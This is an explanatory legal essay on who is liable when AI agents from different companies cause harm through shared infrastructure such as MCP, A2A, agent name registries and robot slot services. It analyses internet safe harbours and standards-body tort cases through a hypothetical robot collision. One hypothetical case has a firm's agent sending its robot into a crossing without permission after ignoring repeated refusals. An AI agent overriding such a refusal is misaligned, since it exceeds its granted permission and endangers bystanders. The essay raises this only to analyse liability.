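# Who is liable when AI agents from different operators cause harm through shared safety infrastructure

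## The parties, the boundary between them, and the legal terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, using tools, accounts or machines. Companies now use agents to buy supplies, book travel and direct robots, and these agents increasingly have to deal with other companies' agents. They do this through things that none of the companies owns, such as a common message format, a registry where agents can look each other up, or a service that assigns turns. When someone is harmed, the fault may lie with one of the agents, with the shared infrastructure, or in how the two interact. The law on who should pay is unsettled, and most of the proposed answers come from internet law, drone traffic rules, payment rules and insurance.

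The *operator* is the company or person that puts an agent to work and sets its task. The *developer* built the model or the agent software, and may also be the operator. *Shared infrastructure* means everything that many operators rely on together: the coordination protocol, its software, the live services and the certificates. The *coordination protocol* is the set of published rules by which the operators' agents exchange messages, claim resources or avoid conflicts. A *service provider* runs a live part of the infrastructure, such as a registry. An *injured third party* is a person who is harmed and has no contract with any operator or service provider.

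### What agents from different operators share today

Two coordination protocols matter most. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The owner of a tool, such as a booking system, puts a program called an MCP server in front of it. The server takes structured requests from the agent's software and returns structured answers, so the owner does not have to build a separate connection for every make of agent. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file listing what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another company's agent reads the card and delegates a task, with no person in between. The phone maker Huawei uses A2A between its own assistant and the agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI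 Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

MCP and A2A no longer belong to the companies that invented them. Both are now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation hosts. MCP moved there in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes it as the largest revision since launch. It comes with a promise that the maintainers will wait at least twelve months after marking a feature for retirement before removing it. A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026.

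The two projects divide authority differently, so a person who wanted to sue over a bad rule would find engineers sitting in their own names in Model Context Protocol and company representatives in A2A. Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, and no company can reserve one. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, Core Maintainers steer the specification, and two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. The project is legally a series of LF Projects, LLC, a limited liability company that must also approve changes to the governance rules. The individuals do have employers. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced a new Core Maintainer as a senior principal engineer at Amazon Web Services. A2A instead has a technical steering committee, and Microsoft (2026) noted the same month that companies including Amazon Web Services, Cisco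 and Google have representatives on it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) examines both protocols and concludes that an agent can show it has technical permission to act, but nothing in the exchange establishes who is legally responsible for it. On an A2A agent card, the publisher enters its own organisation's name and may leave the card unsigned. A signature shows only that whoever holds the key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The paper identifies one partial exception, the Agent Payments Protocol, under which a user signs a mandate that the agent presents to payment services.

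Identity services try to fill part of that gap. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent that receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has registered a look-alike domain and holds a valid web certificate for it, so the payment agent cannot tell the two apart. Under ANS, a registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues a certificate for one particular version of the agent, and records the event in a log that makes later tampering detectable. The authority does not assess whether the agent behaves well, so a reckless agent can still get a certificate. The draft was a working document at the Internet Engineering Task Force and lapsed in October 2026 without becoming a standard. The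 Linux Foundation (2026) had announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard.

Reservation services are less mature, and the nearest working examples come from robotics. Open-RMF is open-source software for buildings where robots from several manufacturers share lifts, doors and corridors, which Open Robotics calls natural bottlenecks. Open Robotics' *RMF Core Overview* explains that each fleet submits its robots' intended paths to a common schedule, which detects conflicts and alerts the fleets, which then negotiate over who gives way. ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* presents a newer component that holds a destination for one robot and notifies the waiting robot when it is free. The *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* includes protocols for reserving shared resources and queuing for them.

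Automated devices are harder to manage on pavements than in hospital corridors because the public walks on pavements. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) outlines how these devices might share kerbsides and pathways with everyone else. Bern Grush told Cities Today, in a discussion of the wider ISO 4448 standard, that they would have to reserve a spot and get permission to use the sidewalk.

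### Four jobs inside the infrastructure

Shared infrastructure involves four jobs, and a mistake in each exposes a different party to liability. One party writes the standard, and another maintains the code that implements it. A third runs the live service, which must respond at any hour when an agent requests a slot. A fourth certifies participants, vouching for their identity or for some requirement they meet.

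One organisation can hold several of these jobs, or all of them. MCP's registry, a public catalogue of the servers through which agents reach tools, opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter, the Registry Working Group, which then had four listed members, does all four jobs. It is responsible for the data format for entries, the specification of the registry's interface, the software libraries for using it, and the hosted service, including uptime and incident response. It also handles the checks by which publishers prove that they own the names they publish under, a modest kind of certification.

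The domain-name company GoDaddy is in a similar position with ANS. It employs the ANS draft's first author and runs a live registry. In its *ANS Developer Documentation*, GoDaddy promises a server certificate and an identity certificate to registrants who pass the domain check. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* reports that agents on the registry also earn a "verified" badge. A customer could easily mistake the badge for a judgment on the agent's safety, when the check behind it concerns the domain.

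Courtney and colleagues discuss the risk of having the same company register agents and keep the log of registrations. An attacker who breaks into that company could forge entries with no independent check. They propose publishing a fingerprint of the log on an outside ledger, and letting an agent register with one company while another keeps the log. Combining the roles makes it easier for an injured person to work out whom to sue, but the defendant will then also hold much of the evidence about its own mistake.

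### Two robots and a narrow crossing

The competing views on liability are easiest to compare on a single accident. Two delivery firms, Firm A and Firm B, each run an AI agent that plans routes and sends out robots. Both firms' robots use a narrow crossing that fits one at a time. A neutral company that neither firm owns runs a slot service for the crossing. An agent requests the crossing, the service grants it a period of time, called a slot, and only the agent holding the slot may send its robot in. A separate standards body wrote the rules for requesting and granting slots. Each firm has a contract with the slot service. A robot from each firm collides with the other on the crossing, and the collision injures a pedestrian, whose loss is $1 million. The pedestrian did nothing wrong and has no contract with anyone involved.

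The technology is fairly ordinary. Agents could call the slot service as a tool through an MCP server and use A2A to swap slots. The service decides who goes, which gives it more authority than the schedule in Open-RMF, which flags conflicts and leaves the fleets to resolve them.

In Case 1, the service grants the same slot twice, so both robots enter with valid permission. The service provider is the obvious defendant. If a bug in open-source scheduling code caused the double grant, the people who maintain the code are possible defendants too. The pedestrian's lawyer will also ask why neither robot's own sensors stopped it.

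**Case 2: one agent enters without a slot.** Firm B's agent sends its robot in without permission, while the service works as designed. Firm B is the natural target for a claim, perhaps along with the developer of its agent if the software tended to ignore refusals. If a certifier vouched only for Firm B's identity, its certification was accurate.

**Case 3: the standard has no rule on when a slot expires.** Suppose Firm A's robot has a slot to cross, but a parked van delays it for ninety seconds. Firm A built its agent to treat a slot as valid until the robot is across. The service provider's system treats the slot as expired after a minute and grants the next one to Firm B. The robots collide, although both firms and the provider complied with the standard. The people who wrote the standard left this gap, but they were not operating any of the systems involved.

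Case 3 is plausible because standards often leave things out, and revisions can create further mismatches. During MCP's twelve-month window, for example, some companies can still rely on an old feature while others have moved to its replacement, with both groups following the rules.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP and A2A as "connective infrastructure" and warns of a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to trace who is accountable. The paper is about very large networks of agents, but the same difficulty arises at the crossing, which involves only two operators, a service provider, a standards body and perhaps a few developers and code maintainers.

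### What the pedestrian can claim, and how the payers settle up

The question "who pays?" covers both whom the injured pedestrian can sue, and for how much, and how the companies divide the damages among themselves. A rule can matter a great deal to the companies without making any difference to the pedestrian.

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In case 1, the pedestrian might prove negligence by showing that the slot service never tested what happens when two requests arrive at the same instant. *Strict liability* is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took care. If the law made robot operators strictly liable for collisions, Firm A would owe the pedestrian in case 1 even though it held a valid slot and had taken every reasonable care. The choice between the two matters most in case 3, where the pedestrian may be unable to prove that anybody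 was careless and so recover nothing under negligence, while strict liability for operators would make firms that followed every rule pay the $1 million.

A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. A statute might protect any slot service that keeps complete records and promptly suspends agents that break the rules. If the service in case 1 met those conditions, the pedestrian could not hold it liable and would have to seek compensation from the firms, which may bear little or no blame.

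Often more than one party is liable. Suppose the court in case 1 puts 60% of the fault on the slot service for the double grant, and 20% on each firm because its robot should have noticed that the crossing was occupied. Under *joint and several liability*, any liable party can be made to pay the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares from them, so the pedestrian could collect the full $1 million from Firm A alone. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, and Firm A owes $200,000. Each party ends up paying the same amount under either rule if all of them can pay, but not if the slot service has no money.

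| | Pedestrian receives | Slot service pays | Firm A pays | Firm B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone can pay | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several, service has no money | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Several, service has no money | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

(The middle row assumes that the two firms divide the missing $600,000 in proportion to their fault, which is common but not universal.) The risk that a defendant cannot pay falls on the other defendants under joint and several liability, and on the injured person under several liability. That risk is real here because a neutral body that runs shared infrastructure may well have few assets of its own.

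Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long had ways to distribute liability across several parties. Yao argues that discussions of AI have neglected them because there is no principled method for working out who contributed what. Srinivasan thinks the current rules assume a single agent, and lists joint and several liability and proportional fault among the options for harm arising between different companies' agents.

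*Recourse* is a company's right, after paying a victim, to recover money from others who were responsible. In case 1, if Firm A has paid the pedestrian $1 million, it can pursue the slot service for $600,000 and Firm B for $200,000. Lawyers usually call this contribution when it is between wrongdoers. Recourse may take years, and Firm A is out of pocket in the meantime.

An *indemnity* is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. The slot service might require every operator to sign one, so that if the pedestrian collects $600,000 from the service, the service can recover that money from Firms A and B. The pedestrian did not sign the contract, so it does not affect their right to sue the service. An indemnity protects the service at its customers' expense, whereas a safe harbour can protect it at the injured person's expense.

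If the slot service's customers agree to a contract disclaiming any guarantee, the disclaimer may well defeat a claim by Firm A. It does not by itself bind the pedestrian, although the provider could still use it to argue that nobody should have relied on the service for safety.

The strength of that argument depends on what the service is for. A mere message carrier moves data between parties, and its users do not rely on it to check whether the contents are sensible. The slot service exists to keep robots from meeting on the crossing, and Firms A and B rely on it to prevent harm. They send robots in faster than they otherwise would, and perhaps with fewer precautions, because holding a slot is supposed to mean that the crossing is empty. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) provides the MCP registry "as is", with no guarantee of accuracy, safety or availability, and developers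 agree not to use it for anything where its failure could lead to death or personal injury. That condition is workable for a catalogue of software tools, but a company that imposed it when selling robots time slots on a public crossing would be forbidding its customers to use the service for its intended purpose.

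## The case for shielding neutral carriers: internet law

The victim of a robbery planned over the phone cannot sue the phone company. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) uses the phone company as the model of a carrier, which does not know what its customers say and is not liable for it. A newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the content. Companies that run shared infrastructure for AI agents would like courts to treat them like phone companies, and their strongest arguments come from internet law.

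### Why immunity might be the right rule

The first argument for shielding neutral carriers is that they handle too much content to review. YouTube's users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute in 2022, and the digital-rights group EFF (2023) argued that even moderately sized platforms could not have people review everything before it appears. Messages between agents may be even harder to check. The message "proceed" from one delivery agent to another is harmless or deadly depending on where their robots are, and a company that only moves messages does not know that.

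A carrier that faced liability would protect itself by refusing customers. Suppose a message service makes $10 a year from each operator, and each operator brings a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of a $1 million judgment against the service. The expected cost is $20 a year, so the service does better without the operator, even if the operator and its customers get thousands of dollars of value from the connection. The service could raise its price by $20, but that works only if it can estimate the risk and already charges its users. A free public catalogue like the MCP registry doesn't charge them.

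Complaints make over-blocking worse. The free-speech group FIRE points out that before Congress acted, even an online service that did not monitor its users' posts could be liable for a post once someone had notified it. The service then had to investigate a huge number of complaints or risk a lawsuit, and taking posts down was cheaper. Similarly, a firm could get a rival's AI agent suspended by alleging that it was dangerous, and the infrastructure company would have little reason to check whether this was true.

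Lawmakers also worried about investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* records Congress's concern that "crippling" copyright liability would slow the internet's growth. EU legislators later credited their own exemptions with letting many new services emerge and grow. Immunity for the carrier also leaves the wrongdoer fully liable. This helps little if the wrongdoer has no money or can't be found, but the injured person ordinarily still has someone to sue.

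### What each shield covers and what ends it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It protects a defendant only if the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information came from someone else. Any system that gives multiple users access to a server counts as an interactive computer service, so the slot service at the crossing would easily meet the first requirement.

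Section 230 does not make protection depend on what the provider knew or whether it acted on a complaint. A provider can usually select material without losing protection, since the definition of covered software includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But a company loses protection for information it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing, because it then counts as a content provider itself. Courts disagree about when a company crosses that line, and in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) a federal appeals court treated the app's recommendations as TikTok's own speech.

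A separate clause of Section 230 protects providers that block objectionable material in good faith. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York decision that treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company could reduce its liability by not moderating. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or certain sex-trafficking claims. It does override inconsistent state law, and most American negligence and product claims arise under state law.

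Copyright has its own rules, in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The safe harbour for conduits in section 512(a) has five conditions:

- someone other than the provider started the transmission;
- an automatic process carried it out, and the provider did not select the material;
- the provider did not choose the recipients, except as an automatic response to someone's request;
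- the provider kept no copy that outsiders could ordinarily reach, and kept no copy for recipients longer than the transmission needed;
- the material went through unmodified.

The provider must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must carry it out reasonably. It has no duty to monitor its network, but it must prove each element of the defence under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Limitation on Liability for Transitory Digital Network Communications*. Companies that host material or run directories face stricter terms. They lose protection if they learn of infringement and do not promptly remove the material or links, or if they profit directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to control.

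The EU's Digital Services Act covers illegal content of any kind. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces its articles in *Liability of providers of intermediary services*. Article 4 protects a "mere conduit" that does not start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. Article 5 protects caching, the temporary storage that makes later delivery faster, if the provider leaves the information unmodified, respects conditions on access and industry rules on updating, and does not interfere with lawful technology for collecting data on use. The provider must also remove its copy promptly once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered removal. Article 6 protects hosts until they know of the illegal content or, for damages claims, until they are aware of facts that make it apparent. They remain protected after that if they act quickly.

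| | Selecting | Modifying | Knowing | Failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Usually safe | Ends it if the provider helps create the content | Safe | Safe |
| Section 512(a), conduits | Ends it | Ends it | Safe | Ends it if the provider has no working policy on repeat infringers |
| EU, conduits | Ends it | Ends it | Safe | Safe, but a court can order action |
| EU, caching | No separate condition | Ends it | Safe if the provider then acts | Ends it after the provider learns of removal or an order |
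| EU, hosting | Ends it if it gives knowledge or control | Ends it if it gives knowledge or control | Safe if the provider then acts | Ends it |

Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in the Council of the European Union's text, a provider loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or if it deliberately collaborates with a user in something illegal. Purely technical changes in transit do not end the exemption, and neither do good-faith voluntary checks. General awareness that some users store illegal material does not count as knowledge. The recitals list domain-name registries and certificate authorities among the services that may qualify. This helps an agent registry claim the exemption, but the registry must still fit one of the three categories.

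### Cox and the provider that knew

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a carrier may know before it has to act. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal uploads to particular internet addresses, and MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years.

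Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice about an account, then suspended access in stages, and after thirteen notices it might terminate the subscriber. During the period in dispute, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, a contrast Sony emphasized. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified.

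A jury found against Cox in 2019 and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works, according to Stohr (2026), in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The award came to about $167 per Cox subscriber. In 2024, an appeals court threw out the award and one of Sony's two theories of liability, and ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to infringement by continuing to serve people it knew were infringing.

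On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding and sent the case back to the lower courts. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the ruling apparently discards an older test that required only knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it.

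Sony argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer a safe harbour to providers that cut off repeat infringers if those providers were never liable. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences, not liability. Justice Sotomayor, with Justice Jackson, thought this made the safe harbour obsolete. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom a more scrupulous competitor had cut off for piracy. She still voted for Cox, on the narrower ground that an infringement notice identified only a connection, so Cox could not tell which member of a household, or which customer of a smaller provider that bought access from Cox, had done the copying.

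A slot service would find it hard to rely on Sotomayor's reasoning, because the service deals with identified agents and could easily know that Firm B's agent had ignored its last forty refusals. It could still quote Thomas, but *Cox* interprets copyright law and concerns responsibility for someone else's wrong. A pedestrian who sues over a double grant claims that the service itself was careless, and negligence does not require intent.

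### Writing a protocol and running a service

Two cryptocurrency disputes are closer to the situation of a company behind an agent protocol. Uniswap is an exchange built from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out trades automatically. Investors lost money on "scam tokens" issued by unidentified people, so they sued the company that developed the protocol, its chief executive and its financial backers. The court dismissed the first version of the case, *Risley v. Uniswap*, in a 2023 opinion that described "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant".

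An appeals court agreed in February 2025, writing that it "defies logic" to hold the developers of smart contracts liable for a third party's misuse of the platform (quoted in CryptoSlate, 2026). But it told the trial court to consider the investors' remaining claims under state law. The investors then alleged that more than 98% of the tokens traded through the interface were scams and that Uniswap had collected over $100 million in fees from fraud. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed those claims too on 2 March 2026, with prejudice, so the investors cannot file them again.

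Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), a law firm's commentary, attributes the result to the marketplace's neutrality and to the fact that Uniswap never held the users' money. Providing generally available infrastructure did not amount to "substantial assistance" to the fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026) adds that the complaint did not sufficiently connect Uniswap's conduct to the investors' losses. A pedestrian hit by two robots holding the same slot would have no difficulty showing such a connection.

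The developers of Tornado Cash have fared worse. The service is a mixer, which pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. US prosecutors accused Roman Storm, a co-founder, of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on a money-transmitting count but reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives the new date as 26 April 2027. Storm's motion for acquittal was still pending in late August 2026. A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He was appealing when Molly White wrote about the case in a newsletter.

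Storm's lawyers cited *Cox* within days of the decision. According to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026), prosecutors responded that Storm and his colleagues had made over 250 changes to the infrastructure while telling victims that they had little control over it. Prosecutors also alleged that the group had discussed feasible safeguards and decided against them. Cox, by contrast, had run a working system of warnings.

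Control after release seems to matter most here. In November 2024 another appeals court held that the US Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts, which nobody can alter, because they were not "property". The Treasury lifted all its Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). Prosecutors could still pursue a person who, they say, kept changing the system around the contracts. These cases don't settle what a careful protocol maintainer owes a stranger, since Storm's case is criminal and *Risley* was about helping with fraud. They do suggest that "we only published the rules" is a much better defence for a standards body, whose liability has its own precedents, than for a company that can patch a live service and suspend its users.

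### How far the analogy stretches

Most of this law concerns copied songs, defamatory posts and stolen money. Section 512 is confined to copyright, so it would not protect a provider whose mistake injures someone. The EU exemptions cover illegal content, and an inaccurate message about a robot's position is probably not illegal content. Section 230 is the most promising of the three for a carrier because it has no exception for physical injury. If Firm A's agent sends Firm B a false position, a neutral relay passes it on unchanged, and a pedestrian is hurt as a result, the relay's operator has a reasonable argument that the pedestrian is trying to hold it responsible for Firm A's information.

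That argument fails when the complaint is about how the defendant built its own system. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash that killed three young men who had been driving at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of them argued that a filter in the messaging app Snapchat, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, encouraged dangerous driving because many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product and Snap could have met its duty without policing anything its users wrote. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Snap was at fault.

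The pedestrian's lawyer would plead a double grant in much the same way, arguing that the software should have locked the slot before answering the next request and could have done so without reading any messages between the firms. A court might hesitate to call an online reservation service a "product", but the lawyer could sue for ordinary negligence instead and make the same point about section 230.

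The slot service also writes its own answers. When Firm A's agent asks for the crossing, the service replies that Firm A may enter between 10:02 and 10:03. The service created that statement, and the EU recitals expressly exclude information that comes from the provider itself from the liability shield. Schneier reports that a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries because they are an expression of Google's own business. Liability is clearer for a grant of permission than for a summary, because the grant does not paraphrase someone else's words.

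The inspection argument is also weak here. A slot service only has to check its own list for an overlapping entry, which is much easier than watching 500 hours of video a minute and is what its customers pay it to do.

Part of the carriers' reply is good. A company that runs a slot service probably also relays messages and hosts a directory, and it should not lose protection for those jobs because it loses protection for the slot service. American copyright law already requires courts to assess each function separately. So a provider could be liable for the slots it grants and remain immune for the messages that agents send each other to swap them.

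They can also argue, less convincingly, that first come, first served involves no judgment, because the service applies a published rule automatically and section 512(a) itself allows a provider to choose recipients as an automatic response to a request. But that exception concerns where to send someone else's material, and the service's own answer remains its own even when it is automated. Treating every customer alike does not make a service passive either. European drone traffic services, for example, must handle data without discrimination, but they still authorise flights.

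The strongest reply is the old Prodigy problem. Suppose a plain message relay considers adding a check that warns when two robots appear to be heading for the same spot. If adding the check makes the relay liable for every collision the check misses, the relay's lawyers will advise against it, and the public will be less safe. A sensible rule would protect the relay when its voluntary warning system fails to spot a danger that somebody else created. Protecting a company that told two robots to enter the same spot at once would be much harder to justify.

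### The three cases under a carrier shield

In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, none of these shields should protect the service provider, because it produced the harmful information and the complaint is about its own software. The internet company that delivered the two grants is rightly left out of the case. A legislature could still extend immunity to the slot service, which would have much the same effect as if the service had no money. The pedestrian could lose the service's share of the damages under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the firms could have to pay that share and be unable to recover it from the service provider, which made the main mistake.

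Immunity works best in case 2, where the service correctly refuses Firm B's agent, the agent enters without a slot anyway, and the pedestrian knows whom to sue. But if the agent had ignored forty earlier refusals and the service had kept it connected for the fees, the service's knowledge of those refusals would still not make it responsible for Firm B's conduct under the reasoning in *Cox*. A condition modelled on section 512's repeat-infringer policy would protect later pedestrians better, because the service would have to suspend agents like Firm B's to keep its immunity.

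In case 3, the standard does not specify when a slot expires, and both firms and the provider have followed it. A company that only relayed the messages is not liable. The slot service is more likely to be liable, because it chose to treat the slot as expired after a minute and to grant the next one without checking that the crossing was clear. Under the reasoning in *Lemmon*, section 230 would probably not protect that design decision. The pedestrian would still have to prove that a careful provider would have waited for Firm A's robot to finish crossing.

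## When those who write standards, maintain code or issue certificates are liable

The body that wrote the rules for the crossing, the people who maintain the scheduling code and the certifier that vouched for Firm B's identity do not relay messages or grant slots. Carrier immunity gives them little protection, because nobody accuses them of passing on someone else's words. A pedestrian who sues them will usually allege negligence, and much of the argument will be about whether they owe a duty of care to strangers. If the court finds that they don't, it will dismiss the claim without considering how careless they were.

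### Swimming pools, blood banks and the duty to strangers

Several of the leading American cases on standards writers concern one trade association, the National Spa and Pool Institute, which published "Suggested Minimum Standards" for home pools. Richard Meyers became quadriplegic in 1984 after diving into the shallow end of a pool. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), the Superior Court of New Jersey dismissed his claim against the institute, holding that the institute owed no duty to people who used its members' pools.

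Three years later, in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled the other way, holding that the institute had to take care in writing its standards. Kenneth Halpern broke his neck diving from a board into his own pool and died about eight months later. The pool met the institute's standards for that type of board, but an expert stated that it was too small for safe diving. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the institute had been careless.

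The two courts disagreed mainly about control. The New Jersey judge noted that the institute could not make its members follow the standards and could at most expel them. He relied partly on a New York case about a man injured while inflating a tyre on the wrong size of rim. A trade association had published guidelines for matching tyres to rims, but it neither required nor monitored their use, so the New York court found that it owed him no duty.

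The Alabama court thought control was unnecessary. The institute had no obligation to write standards, but once it chose to write them, it had to do so carefully. The court applied section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that section, someone who undertakes a service for another, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person, can be liable for physical harm caused by performing it carelessly. They are liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that the other party owed the third person, or if the harm resulted from someone's reliance on the service. Halpern had never heard of the standards, but the court said that the pool builder's reliance on them could be enough. A pedestrian who knows nothing about slot protocols would likewise need to argue that someone else's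 reliance was enough.

The facts differed too. Meyers claimed only that the institute knew shallow diving was dangerous and did too little about it, not that its standards were wrong. Halpern's estate claimed that the standards themselves approved a dangerous combination of board and pool. The Alabama court said it might have reached the same result on Meyers's facts, but it rejected the New Jersey court's reasoning.

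The association had much more control in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), which reached New Jersey's highest court. William Snyder contracted HIV from blood platelets he received during heart surgery in August 1984. The association had not collected or supplied the platelets, but it inspected and accredited the blood bank that did, and the state accepted the association's inspections in place of its own. The blood bank's director called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center."

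Blood banks did not yet have a direct test for HIV. A jury found that the association should have recommended "surrogate testing", here screening donated blood for a hepatitis antibody common among people at high risk of AIDS. It put 30% of the responsibility on the association, which came to $405,000 of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The association had argued that the evidence about blood and AIDS was inconclusive, but the court held that harm need only be foreseeable to create a duty. A doctor who represented the association wrote in an internal memo in December 1982 that blood probably spread the disease. The following March, he assured the public that the chance of catching it from a transfusion was "remote".

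Knowledge of the danger mattered even more in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (2000), from the Court of Appeals of Washington. Shawn Meneely, aged 16, broke his neck in 1991 diving from a board that the pool institute's standards allowed for that general type of pool. In 1974, a study the institute had commissioned concluded that the water would not reliably slow divers enough to keep them from hitting the bottom dangerously hard. The institute kept the standard and published a brochure advising divers to "steer up" once in the water. A jury held it responsible for 60% of Meneely's $11 million in damages, and the appeals court affirmed.

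The California Court of Appeal, in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), reached the opposite result from *Snyder* about the same association, the same screening advice and a transfusion four months later. The court asked whether the association could have foreseen that the measures the patient wanted would make blood safer. One expert estimated that the hepatitis test might have prevented about 21% of cases, but others feared that people at high risk would donate just to get tested. No national blood-banking organisation or government agency recommended such surrogate testing at the time. The court refused to let a jury punish the association, with hindsight, for taking the majority side in a scientific debate. Judge Amos, dissenting in part, objected that such a narrow question left open whether the association owed patients any duty at all.

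| | Control over members | Reliance on the standard | Knowledge of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meyers*, Superior Court of New Jersey | Too little | Court rejected the argument | Injury not foreseeable | No duty |
| *King*, Supreme Court of Alabama | Not required | Builder's reliance could be enough | Harm foreseeable if the institute was careless | Duty; case continued |
| *Snyder*, New Jersey Supreme Court | Inspection and accreditation | Blood banks, hospitals and patients | Internal memos | Liable for 30% |
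| *N.N.V.*, California Court of Appeal | Not the deciding issue | Foreseeable, but not enough | Experts disagreed about the remedy | No duty |
| *Meneely*, Court of Appeals of Washington | No formal power, but strong commercial pressure | Manufacturers followed it | The institute's own study | Liable for 60% |

No single national rule determines whether trade associations owe a duty to the public. vLex's article *Trade Association Tort Liability* reports that a federal court in Florida followed *King* after Hurricane Andrew tore off roofs. But the law firm Venable (2009) found that courts had repeatedly rejected such a duty when people accused trade associations of hiding dangers. A standards body is most at risk of liability when it has good evidence that its own rule is dangerous, others visibly build to that rule, and it neither changes the rule nor warns anyone.

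### Free code and the company that builds it in

Open-source licences let anyone use and change software for free, but users get no warranty. The widely used MIT licence provides the code "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage. The Apache License 2.0, which covers A2A and some of the open-source software that coordinates drone traffic, has similar terms but makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

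These terms can stop the slot service from suing the maintainers, but like any contract disclaimer, they do not bind the pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to show that the maintainers owed a duty to strangers, which may be difficult. If the maintainers wrote a general scheduling library and did not know anyone would use it to run a robot crossing, they hardly undertook to protect pedestrians. The claim is stronger if they advertised the code as a collision-avoidance system and told operators to depend on it.

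The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Neither contributing code to a project nor posting it in an open repository without a commercial purpose counts as putting a product on the market. A supplier loses the exemption by charging for the software, or by requiring personal data in exchange and using it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

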